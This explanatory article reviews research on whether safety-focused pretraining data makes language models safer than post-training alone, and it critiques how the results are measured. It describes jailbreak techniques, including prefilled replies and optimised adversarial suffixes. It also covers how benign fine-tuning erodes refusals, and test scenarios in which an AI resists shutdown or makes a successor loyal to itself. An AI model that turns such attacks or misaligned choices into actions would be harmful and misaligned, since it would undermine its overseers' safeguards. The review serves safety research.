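# Whether safety-focused pretraining data makes language models safer than post-training alone

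## How language models are trained and where safety data can enter

Safety-focused pretraining means changing the text a language model first trains on, so that the finished model is less likely to help with harmful requests, write abuse or act against the people who use and run it. Most developers first train a model on a very large body of text and only afterwards train it to refuse dangerous requests. Some research groups have tried starting earlier, by removing, rewriting, labelling or adding text in the original corpus. They disagree about whether this makes the finished model any safer than the later training alone would, and their disagreement is about what each stage of training does.

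### From raw text to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the tokens which do come next in real text get higher probabilities. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

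loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 at that point, the token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gives 0.01, the token adds about 4.6, and training changes the parameters more. The formula does not distinguish good text from bad, so a model that trains on a first-aid manual, a racist forum and a guide to credit card fraud gets better at continuing all three.

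Pretraining, the first and longest stage, applies this procedure to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. A base model may follow "How do I pick a lock?" with instructions, another question, or a complaint about locksmiths, because all of these follow similar lines somewhere online. Midtraining comes at the end of pretraining or just after it, and applies the same procedure to far fewer, more carefully chosen documents.

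Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written conversations, still by next-token prediction, so that it imitates the assistant's replies. The safety data here consists of harmful requests paired with refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks a sum or runs code, or another language model acting as a judge.

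Developers of most commercial models keep the size of each training stage secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters and comes in two main versions: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first.

| Stage | Material | Amount for the 7B model |
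|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Midtraining, long documents | Long papers mixed with the midtraining text | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Conversations | 3.4 billion tokens (Instruct), 45.4 billion (Think) |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse replies | 260,000 pairs (Instruct), 150,000 (Think) |
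| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a scorer; the model writes the text | No fixed corpus |

The Think version was therefore trained on roughly 130 tokens of pretraining data for every token of supervised fine-tuning data. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts, or 4 percent, come from safety datasets. Token counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance between pretraining and post-training. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report, partly because the team ran each step several times to find good settings.

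### Five things to do to the text

The most common intervention is to remove harmful documents. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) score web text from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (hate speech, threats, instructions for crime). Two automatic classifiers score each document and the higher score counts, because the team would rather lose harmless text than keep harmful text. A passage calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government scores 4, so a filter that keeps only documents scored 0 discards it. Scoring models also make mistakes. One that the team tested gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

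Filters can also target text that is not harmful in the ordinary sense. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filter out text about artificial intelligence, including text about fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. Their blocklist caught 9.3 percent of the pretraining data.

Rewriting keeps a document's subject but changes how it is presented. In an example from Maini and colleagues, the original is a bare web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. A language model turns it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it grew out of racism. The model's instructions require every sentence to be safe even when read alone. Early versions produced text so cautious that it left out key facts, and the team got better results by asking for a script that a teacher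 could read aloud.

A developer can also keep harmful text and label it. Maini and colleagues insert a harmfulness tag, a special token used nowhere else, at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5 percent of each passage's length. The model learns to predict the tag where text turns dangerous, so software can steer its output away from continuations in which the tag is likely. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cuts documents into short segments and adds a verdict after each one. A paragraph on gardening is labelled "Safe", while one describing a beating is labelled "Unsafe: Violent" and followed by a marker that ends the text, which trains the model to stop there. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses longer labels, inserting first-person comments of about 53 tokens that judge the preceding text against a written list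 of values.

Developers can also add text to the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues take web pages with scores of 4 or 5 and have a language model convert them into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses, explains why, and offers an alternative if there is one. A page advertising stolen card numbers might become a conversation in which a student asks how to use such a number and a teacher refuses and explains how fraud harms its victims. A further step turns the dialogue into an article like those on educational websites, keeping the moral reasoning but removing the speakers. The refusals resemble those in ordinary post-training, but they are mixed in with the rest of the pretraining data, and the speakers have many different names and occupations.

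The last kind of addition is text about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues had language models write millions of synthetic documents, including news stories, lecture transcripts, research papers and film plots, in which an AI system is tempted to misbehave but acts honestly. The documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reproduces one of them, a film outline called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI named Astra is checking another AI's code and chooses to be open with the humans in charge rather than deceptive. Such documents are based on the idea that a base model picks up some expectation of what an AI assistant does from everything written about AI. Tice and colleagues call this expectation the alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when a prompt casts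 it as an assistant.

Some experiments test one of these interventions alone, and others combine several. The full recipe of Maini and colleagues combines filtering, rewriting, tags, refusals and moral lessons, so its overall result does not show which of them produced it.

Developers can add the altered text from the first token, in midtraining only, or in both. Starting from the first token means training a model from scratch, and Tice and colleagues report that each of their runs, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Midtraining can start from an existing base model, so OpenAI chose it as the easier option to test and adopt. Researchers define midtraining differently. Minder and colleagues use the term for the last part of a single pretraining run, while Tice and colleagues use it for a separate stage of 50 billion tokens with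 partly new material.

### The question

Two models of the same design can be given different pretraining, one standard and one with safety-focused data, and then the same post-training. The question is whether the model with safety-focused data behaves more safely.

Models trained on safety data should be compared with models that have had the same post-training, including the normal safety training. A base model that had read moral lessons would probably write fewer vile things than one that had not, but few developers put base models in front of the public. Maini and colleagues put refusal examples into the fine-tuning of every model they compare, including the one with standard pretraining, though their tagged models also get some tagged examples at this stage. Tice and colleagues give all their models identical fine-tuning and DPO, with 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations.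 OpenAI left safety training out of the later stages to isolate the effect of midtraining, so its experiment tests the related but different question of whether that effect outlasts training for reasoning and coding.

There are decent reasons to expect that safety-focused pretraining data doesn't make models safer than post-training alone. Post-training comes last, and it trains the model directly on the situation that matters, in which a user asks an assistant for something harmful. A page about lynching that was rewritten for pretraining is only indirectly relevant to that situation. If some tens of thousands of refusals are enough to make a model decline with or without safety-focused pretraining, the head start from that pretraining disappears and the expense of altering the corpus was wasted.

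There are also decent reasons to expect safety-focused pretraining data to make models safer than post-training alone. Post-training may change how a model answers without changing much else about the model. Minder and colleagues worry that values added after pretraining are only a "thin overlay". They build on the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training assembles the assistant from them. If so, the model can still imitate the unpleasant ones. This could matter when an attacker controls the opening of the model's reply, writes "Sure, here is" and lets the model continue. If post-training has mostly taught the model to begin its replies with a refusal, little then prevents it from continuing with whatever it learned from the pretraining text. Further training on a harmless subject might also remove those values, even without an attacker.

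Even if the overlay worry is right, cleaner text may not fix it, because harmful answers can follow from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues give a medical example. Patients need to be warned that a certain drug can cause heart failure, but the same fact answers the question of how to give somebody heart failure. A corpus that leaves out such answers still contains the warning, and a capable model may infer the harmful answer from it unaided.

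There are four views on the question. Maini and colleagues hold that safety must be built in early, because training a model to refuse does not remove what it has already learned. Tice and colleagues emphasize accounts of well-behaved AI, which they think will give a model good expectations of its own conduct that later training can build on. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmful text should stay in the corpus, since a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it later. The fourth view is that post-training determines the outcome, whatever the pretraining data contained. Its proponents can cite the OpenAI experiment, although the researchers who ran it still think that shaping a model's expectations before reinforcement learning is worth pursuing.

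## How the safety gap is defined and measured

Let s(P, T) be the share of test prompts on which a model behaves unsafely, where P is its pretraining data and T is all the training that came afterwards. The safety gap is then

G(T) = s(standard, T) − s(safety, T)

If a model with standard pretraining complies with 12 of 100 harmful requests and a model with safety-focused pretraining data complies with 5, the gap is 7 percentage points. A positive gap means the safety data helped, provided nothing else differs between the two models. The gap doesn't measure usefulness. A model that refuses everything complies with no harmful requests, so researchers usually check for over-refusal as well.

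### When to measure it

If T is no training, G compares two base models. Maini and colleagues found that their standard base model complied with 44 percent of harmful prompts and their safety-pretrained one with 11 percent. This shows that the data changed the model, but not that the finished assistant is safer.

Base models also need a different test, because a base model may follow a harmful request with more requests instead of an answer, which would count as safe. Maini and colleagues therefore rewrote harmful requests as unfinished sentences for the model to complete, along the lines of "To hot-wire a car, start by". These prompts differ from the ones a finished assistant gets, so subtracting a gap measured after post-training from the 33-point gap doesn't show how much of it survives.

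If T is ordinary post-training, G answers the main question directly, because this is the model that people use. But a floor effect can hide the gap, which can never exceed the standard model's own unsafe rate. If that model complies with 2 percent of requests, the gap is at most 2 points. After safety tuning, all the models that Maini and colleagues tested had attack success rates near zero. They call these scores "misleading", since the models' rates diverged again after further training. They may be right, but the models may also have been about equally safe until someone trained them further. A harder test helps to decide between these explanations. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) add to each request a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to make the model comply.

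If T is post-training followed by benign fine-tuning, G measures how well safety lasts. This matters a lot to a company that adapts an open model to its own business, but little to someone using a model that nobody will train again. A gap that appears only after the fine-tuning supports the claim that safety data makes safe behaviour harder to lose, which is narrower than the claim that it makes models safer.

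A model can finish with a better score because it started with one or because it lost less on the way. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, separate the two. They define refusal erosion as the refusal rate before a training step minus the rate afterwards, and protection as the standard model's erosion minus the safety model's. If every reply that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, then

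protection = G(after the step) − G(before the step)

In the main experiment, the refusal rate of a small model whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text fell by 32.2 points during DPO. The rate fell by 24.0 points for a matching model whose pretraining ended with safety text, so the protection was 8.2 points. But a classifier that measured harm instead of refusals found at most a weak difference between the two models, and the model with safety text also refused more harmless requests. A gap in refusals may therefore be much larger than the gap in harm.

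### Toxicity, bias and truthfulness tests

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each one 25 times, and a classifier, usually Google's Perspective API, gives every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Researchers report the average of each opening's highest score, or the share of openings with at least one continuation above 0.5. Both figures depend heavily on the number of tries. A model with a 2 percent chance of writing a toxic continuation has about a 40 percent chance of writing at least one in 25 tries. The classifier also gives higher scores to text that contains swear words or the names of groups that people often insult online, so it can rate a friendly sentence about gay people as more toxic than politely worded contempt.

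ToxiGen contains about 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless, mostly without slurs. Some researchers have a model continue the statements and score the result with a classifier. Others ask the model whether a statement is hateful, which tests whether it recognises hate, not whether it writes it. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable. Maini and colleagues trained one of their safety filters partly on 3,000 toxic ToxiGen statements, so a good ToxiGen score for a model trained on the filtered text would be weaker evidence than the same score on unrelated material.

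BBQ measures bias with multiple-choice questions about short stories. A story might mention a young man and an old man and ask which of them forgot an appointment. If the story gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions add a fact that determines the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype. Let b be the share of answers that fit the stereotype, among those that pick a person. The bias score is 2b − 1, so 0 means no lean. For stories without a clue, this score is multiplied by the error rate. A model too weak to follow the story picks people more or less at random, so its b is close to one half and it looks unbiased.

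CrowS-Pairs also gives its ideal score, 50 percent, to a model that chooses at random. It consists of about 1,500 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. Common words get higher probabilities than rare ones, so a preference within a pair may reflect word frequency as much as prejudice. One advantage of the test is that it works on base models without changes.

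TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. When the model writes its own answers, a judge marks each one as true or false, and "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model can therefore raise its score by learning to decline awkward questions, without knowing anything more. This is a problem when the training being tested includes refusals. Researchers can guard against it by also scoring whether answers are informative. The multiple-choice version avoids the problem, but its scores depend on which wrong answers the test offers.

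### Attack success rate

HarmBench, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and TDC (from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge) are lists of harmful requests. JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from AdvBench and TDC, so the four lists are not fully independent. A judge labels the model's reply to each request as harmful or not, and the attack success rate is the fraction of requests that get a harmful reply.

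In most of the safety pretraining experiments, the "attack success rate" involves no attack, because the researchers send the requests unaltered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls this measure the baseline unsafe-response rate and reserves "attack success rate" for requests altered to get past the model's defences. A low score on unaltered requests suggests that the model is safer with careless or unskilled users, but it tells us little about determined ones.

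The number of attempts matters as much here as it does for toxicity. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1 percent chance per attempt, which rises to roughly 60 percent over 90 attempts. The effect is also large in practice. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent plain requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 replies to each, with sampling set to be very random. At least one reply was harmful for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for the same requests, but it drew only one reply to each and used a different judge.

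The requests themselves are another weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the earlier study's "harmful" requests included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests in the political category. HarmBench is better, but some of its requests are for copyrighted text, and a model that never memorised a song scores as safe because it can't recite it.

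Then there is the judge. Suppose that a model's true unsafe rate is α, that the judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies, and that it wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected score is

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap equals the true gap times (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. An imperfect judge then makes the gap look smaller than it is, which is tolerable. Unequal error rates are much worse because they can produce a gap between equally unsafe models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's replies correctly, yet the models score 46 and 60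 percent, a 14-point gap. These scores follow if the judge catches 76 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones for the first model, against 90 and 30 percent for the second.

This could happen in safety pretraining experiments, because models trained on thousands of explained refusals may phrase their own replies differently. Researchers should therefore check the judge separately on each model's replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier, which Maini and colleagues and Sam and colleagues both use, caught 97.4 percent of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful replies, so scores from different judges shouldn't be compared directly.

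Searching replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" takes less compute. Lu and colleagues looked for ten such phrases in the first 300 characters of each reply, and the results matched a trained classifier's on 97 to 99 percent of replies. This method will wrongly count a reply as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps anyway.

### Questions with two options

None of these tests covers an AI system that lies to its developers or resists being switched off. To test for this, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The score is the share of misaligned choices. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Each question appears in eight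 formats, with four wordings and both orders of the options, because small models often pick whichever answer comes first.

The same questions can be used before and after post-training, so the gaps can be compared. On the main set of questions, the base model with standard pretraining chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, while the base model pretrained with added stories of well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time, a gap of 36 points. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models chose it 34 and 9 percent of the time, a gap of 25 points.

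The team wrote its training stories around 2,671 of these questions, averaging about 2,800 aligned stories per question, so the model trained on them could have memorised the answers. The team kept the other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, out of the story-writing. On those, the standard base model scored 40 percent and the story-trained one 6 percent, so the effect isn't just memorisation, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions and they are similar in style. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so a standard model at 45 percent may have no settled preference, and the stories may have taught the other model to spot which option sounds responsible. Choosing the right option in a written question is also much easier than acting well over a long task, as Tice and colleagues accept.

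### A worked example

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compare two models with 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2-1.7B had standard pretraining. SafeLM-1.7B is the model that Maini and colleagues built with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Both then had the same kind of safety post-training, followed by one pass through GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The percentages that Shang and colleagues report all correspond to whole numbers of replies if the four tests have 320, 50, 100 and 520 prompts, which gives these counts of harmful replies:

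| Test | Prompts | Standard, before maths | Standard, after maths | Safety, before maths | Safety, after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 320 | 10 | 48 | 2 | 7 |
| TDC | 50 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts | 990 | 17 | 99 | 2 | 8 |
| Average of the four rates | | 2.58% | 14.16% | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Rate over all prompts | | 1.72% | 10.00% | 0.20% | 0.81% |

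The gap between the averages is 2.58 − 0.16 = 2.42 points before the mathematics training and 14.16 − 0.80 = 13.36 points afterwards. The gap grew by 10.94 points, which is what Lu and colleagues mean by protection.

The absolute gap grew more than fivefold after the mathematics training, but the relative gap did not change. The safety-pretrained model's unsafe rate was 94 percent lower than the standard model's both before and after the training.

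The absolute gap is more reliable here because the ratio rests on only two harmful replies, and ratios are mostly noise when harmful replies are this rare. If the safety-pretrained model had given harmful replies to two more HarmBench requests before the mathematics training, its advantage would have fallen from roughly 16-fold to 8-fold, while the absolute gap would have changed by less than 0.2 points.

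The size of the gap also depends on how the results are averaged. Taking the mean of the four percentages gives each TDC prompt as much weight as ten AdvBench prompts. If all 990 prompts count equally, the standard model's rate after the mathematics training is exactly 10 percent, and the gap shrinks from 13.36 to 9.19 points. Neither method is wrong, but counting prompts equally gives the most weight to AdvBench, which supplies more than half of them and turned out to be the easiest of the four tests.

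Small tests are also imprecise. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard model's 20 percent on TDC has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 points, so its true rate is plausibly between about 9 and 31 percent. The formula doesn't work for the other model's zero out of 50, because it gives an error of zero even though a true rate of up to about 6 percent would be compatible with that result. Across all four tests, the standard error of the 13.36-point gap is about 1.8 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap.

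A difference in general capability might explain the safety gap. On four general tests, the safety-pretrained model averaged 27.42 percent and the standard model averaged 48.00 percent. The safety-pretrained model scored barely above chance on MMLU (26.56 percent, with four options per question) and CommonsenseQA (21.13 percent, with five). It may fail to give harmful help because it can't give much help of any kind. Mathematics training may also affect it differently from a model that could already solve a third of the problems.

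The safety-pretrained model's lower capability is more likely due to less training than to safety pretraining, which Shang and colleagues treat as a possible cause. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the standard model was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the version Shang and colleagues tested, lists 600 billion, about one eighteenth as much. Maini and colleagues also trained a baseline on unaltered web data, and it was just as weak, scoring 27.4 percent on MMLU against 28.8 percent for their safety-pretrained model.

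That baseline is a much better comparison. It averaged 42.8 percent over nine general tests, and the safety-pretrained model averaged 42.9 percent. After mathematics fine-tuning, their attack success rates were 38.8 and 20.0 percent, a gap of 18.8 points between equally capable models. The confound therefore invalidates the calculation above, but there is still an effect. Oddly, what appears to be the same safety recipe scored 20.0 percent in one laboratory and 0.80 percent in another, on the same four tests. Shang and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, whereas Sam and colleagues, who reuse much of the Maini set-up, sample from the ten likeliest and average five replies. Different fine-tuning settings may account for some of the rest. Because results vary this much between laboratories, unsafe rates from different papers can't be subtracted from one another.

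### Three fair comparisons

Most of the experiments give both models the same post-training, as the main question requires, but the model with safety pretraining data has then seen far more safety text in total. Maini and colleagues' rewritten web text alone comes to about 100 billion tokens, while their post-training uses a few ordinary collections of conversations. If the model with safety pretraining data is safer, perhaps any developer could get the same result with more safety post-training instead.

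Giving two models the same total number of safety tokens, one early in training and the other late, would show whether timing matters apart from the amount of safety data. This is hard to do well because nobody fine-tunes on 100 billion tokens of refusals and moral lessons, and text that suits pretraining may not suit a chat format. Sam and colleagues run a partial version of this comparison. They train every model on 600 billion tokens in total and vary when the safety data starts, but they acknowledge that the models that start earlier also see more safety data.

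The models should also be equally capable. The simplest way to arrange this is to give them the same design and number of training tokens, then compare their general test scores. Maini and colleagues' models pass this check easily. Tice and colleagues' models come close, averaging 49 percent for the standard model and 45 percent for the one given stories throughout pretraining. Shang and colleagues could have passed it by using a standard model trained on only 600 billion tokens.

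An experiment can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Shang and colleagues match post-training but not safety tokens or capability, so their 13.36-point gap is best read as the difference between two particular models.

### Single training runs

Even with a perfectly matched pair, randomness in training remains a source of error. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training documents. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce somewhat different models, and testing one of them on more prompts doesn't show how much the other would differ.

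Repeating a pretraining run is expensive, so researchers mostly report variation from other sources. The error bars of Tice and colleagues cover the eight question formats. They say they couldn't afford more seeds and cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds. Sam and colleagues show the spread over five sets of replies from the same model. Lu and colleagues repeat the fine-tuning and DPO with three seeds. In one of their variations, where safety text made up only about 0.1 percent of the preceding training, the protection was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so a single run could easily have shown the opposite effect.

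If the unsafe rate varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of σ, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ is 3 points, that is 4.2 points. A gap of 25 or 36 points would then be very unlikely to arise by chance alone. A gap of 8 would be suggestive evidence of a real difference, and a gap of 2 or 3 would be almost no evidence.

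## The case for building safety in during pretraining

Maini and colleagues think that developers begin safety training too late, because "alignment is not unlearning". By the time a model learns to refuse, it has already trained on fraud guides and racist forums, and in their view, training on thousands of refusals cannot remove what it learned from them.

Advocates of building safety in during pretraining mainly cite the poor record of unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something specific. They argue that if deliberate attempts to delete knowledge mostly fail, refusal training is unlikely to do much better, because it only teaches the model to respond differently to harmful requests. An attacker or a later round of training can bring the old response back. Maini and colleagues compare a model to an onion. Post-training can peel away risks near the surface, but it barely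 reaches the ones the model absorbed early, which lie at the core.

The team models its remedy on raising children, who should hear about war and racism from adults who explain them, rather than discover them alone or never hear of them. The comparison explains why the team doesn't simply delete unsafe text. But it is weak evidence, because children meet hard subjects gradually, whereas the team mixes all its material into the training data from the first token.

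### From unsafe pages to training text

The pipeline starts with the 0-to-5 safety scores described earlier. Mild swearing scores a 1, and medical advice without a disclaimer scores a 2. Stereotypes and moderate violence score a 3, while slurs, conspiracy theories and detailed accounts of crime score a 4.

GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample of web pages, and these scores serve as the reference. Scoring a whole corpus this way would cost too much, so two cheaper classifiers score the rest. One is Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model that follows the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other is a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on scored examples, including 3,000 posts from the forum 4chan and 3,000 abusive comments from a public collection.

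False alarms, like the one about the motorised sunglasses, remove some harmless text from the corpus. Misses matter more, because they leave unsafe text in the supposedly safe part. *Beyond Safe Data*, by Li and colleagues, tested a classifier that Maini and colleagues had released. It caught 70 percent of the unsafe replies in the paper's collection and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the safe ones. The pipeline's pair of classifiers should do better, but some unsafe text will have got through.

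Documents that score 0 stay as they are. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrites those that score 1 to 3, using one of a dozen prompts chosen at random. One page might become a podcast script and another a textbook chapter, a talk or a conversation between friends. The published prompts all require text for children of about middle-school age that explains why a sensitive idea is sensitive. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has more than 100 billion tokens.

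Text that scores 4 or 5 is too harmful to rewrite in this way, so the same pipeline turns it into the refusal dialogues described earlier, a collection called RefuseWeb. The requests in these dialogues cover harassment, malware, fraud, disinformation, invasions of privacy and several other harms, and the writer is instructed to decline without judging the person who asks. Llama then converts the dialogues into the moral education articles.

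The harmfulness tag instead leaves the harmful text in the corpus. The team settled on a tagging rate of 5 percent after 3 and 10 percent gave worse results. The tag is meant to teach the model to represent safe and unsafe text differently, and Sam and colleagues found some support for this. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity told safe from unsafe text more cleanly when the safety data started earlier in pretraining, especially when that data included tags.

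### Decoding with the tag

A model that has learned where the tag belongs can still write harmful text. Maini and colleagues therefore wrote SafeBeam, which uses the tag to change decoding, the procedure that picks each next token from the model's probabilities.

SafeBeam builds on beam search, an older method that keeps several partial replies, called beams, and extends them all in parallel. At each step the program does the following:

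1. It extends every beam with each of the N tokens that the model considers most likely.
2. For each extended beam, it asks the model how likely the harmfulness tag would be as the next token.
3. It throws away the half of the extended beams with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the k beams that the model considers most likely overall.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's car, and the search keeps two beams. The candidates are "Use a" (probability 0.4, tag probability 0.30), "First, slide" (0.3 and 0.25), "I can't" (0.2 and 0.01) and "Call a" (0.1 and 0.02). Ordinary beam search would keep "Use a" and "First, slide". SafeBeam drops those two, which have the highest tag probabilities, and the reply continues as a refusal or as advice to call a locksmith.

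The program always discards half of the candidates, so when all of them are dangerous, it still keeps the less dangerous half. When all of them are harmless, it discards half based on tiny differences in tag probability, which may make the wording a bit worse. It also takes more computation, because the model has to predict the next token for every candidate, not just for the k beams that survive.

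A bigger limitation is that SafeBeam works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. A company that serves its own model can do so, but a user who downloads the model and wants harmful answers can switch back to ordinary decoding.

### Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models

Maini and colleagues trained models of the SmolLM2 design with and without their changes to the data. About a tenth of the post-training material was refusal training. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

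| When tested | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After safety post-training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The gap the team highlights between the base models, 44 versus 11 percent, therefore depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained base model complied with 28.8 percent of the prompts, which reduces the gap from 33 points to about 15.

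Comparing the first and last rows of the table gives the best support for the view that post-training adds a layer of refusals over what a model learned in pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the standard model's rate of harmful responses returned to within about 5 points of its base rate, and the safety-pretrained model's to within about 6 points. School mathematics contains no instructions for crime, so the fine-tuning can't have taught either model to help with it. More plausibly, fine-tuning weakened the refusals, and each model moved back towards what it had learned in pretraining. The match may be partly coincidence, because the base models were tested with unfinished sentences and the later models with requests.

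The table also shows that the safety-pretrained model lost much of its safety after fine-tuning on arithmetic. Maini and colleagues describe the increase in its rate of complying with harmful requests as marginal, but with ordinary decoding the rate rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent. The standard model's rate rose by 37.2 points and the safety-pretrained model's by 22.3, so the protection, as defined earlier, was 14.9 points, which is still a large benefit.

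The paper's best-known result is a reduction in failure rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent (8.3 in the body of the preprint), and the lower figure requires SafeBeam. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Maini and colleagues give the same two figures as scores on standard safety benchmarks, without mentioning that the models had first been fine-tuned on mathematics. A reader could easily take 38.8 percent for the failure rate of an ordinary post-trained model, which was 1.6 percent.

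### Which changes to the data helped

The team trained a series of models, adding one kind of text at a time to find out what each contributes. All rates below were measured after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web data | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
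| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | −5.1 or −2.1 |
| Adding the tag and SafeBeam | 8.3% | −11.7 or −14.7 |

The paper gives 20.0 percent for moral education in its text but 23.0 percent in its bar charts. The higher figure reduces the 18.8-point gap given earlier to 15.8 points. On either figure, moral education reduced the rate by less than rewriting (10.2 points) or refusal dialogues (8.5 points) did. Maini and colleagues nevertheless write that moral education brings the largest gain.

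Moral education may still be useful. The team made those articles from the refusal dialogues and added them afterward, so they mostly repeat lessons the dialogues had already covered. If the team had added moral education first, it might have received the larger share of the credit. Each row also appears to rest on a single pretraining run, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance.

In the last step, the tag and the special decoding method, SafeBeam, together account for 11.7 to 14.7 points of the 30.5-point drop in the rate, or roughly 40 to 50 percent. The published rates don't separate the two effects because the team reports the tagged model's result with SafeBeam. Li and colleagues judge the tag to be much less effective without SafeBeam. But SafeBeam also needs a model that predicts the tag well, and a model that was trained on the tag only in fine-tuning still had a rate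 of about 30 percent. Changes to the data alone bring the rate down to 20 or 23 percent, and getting it to 8 percent also requires control over how the model generates text.

In the most surprising row, a model trained only on the safest text (a score of 0) complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of unsafe text in training, without which a model can't learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues, who share much of the set-up, likewise found that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four they compared. A five-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that filtering does harm. It is better evidence that filtering alone doesn't help much, because only an unusually unlucky run would mask a large benefit.

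Lower capability doesn't explain these differences, since the intermediate models tested for general ability did about as well as the two compared earlier.

### Does the model refuse too much?

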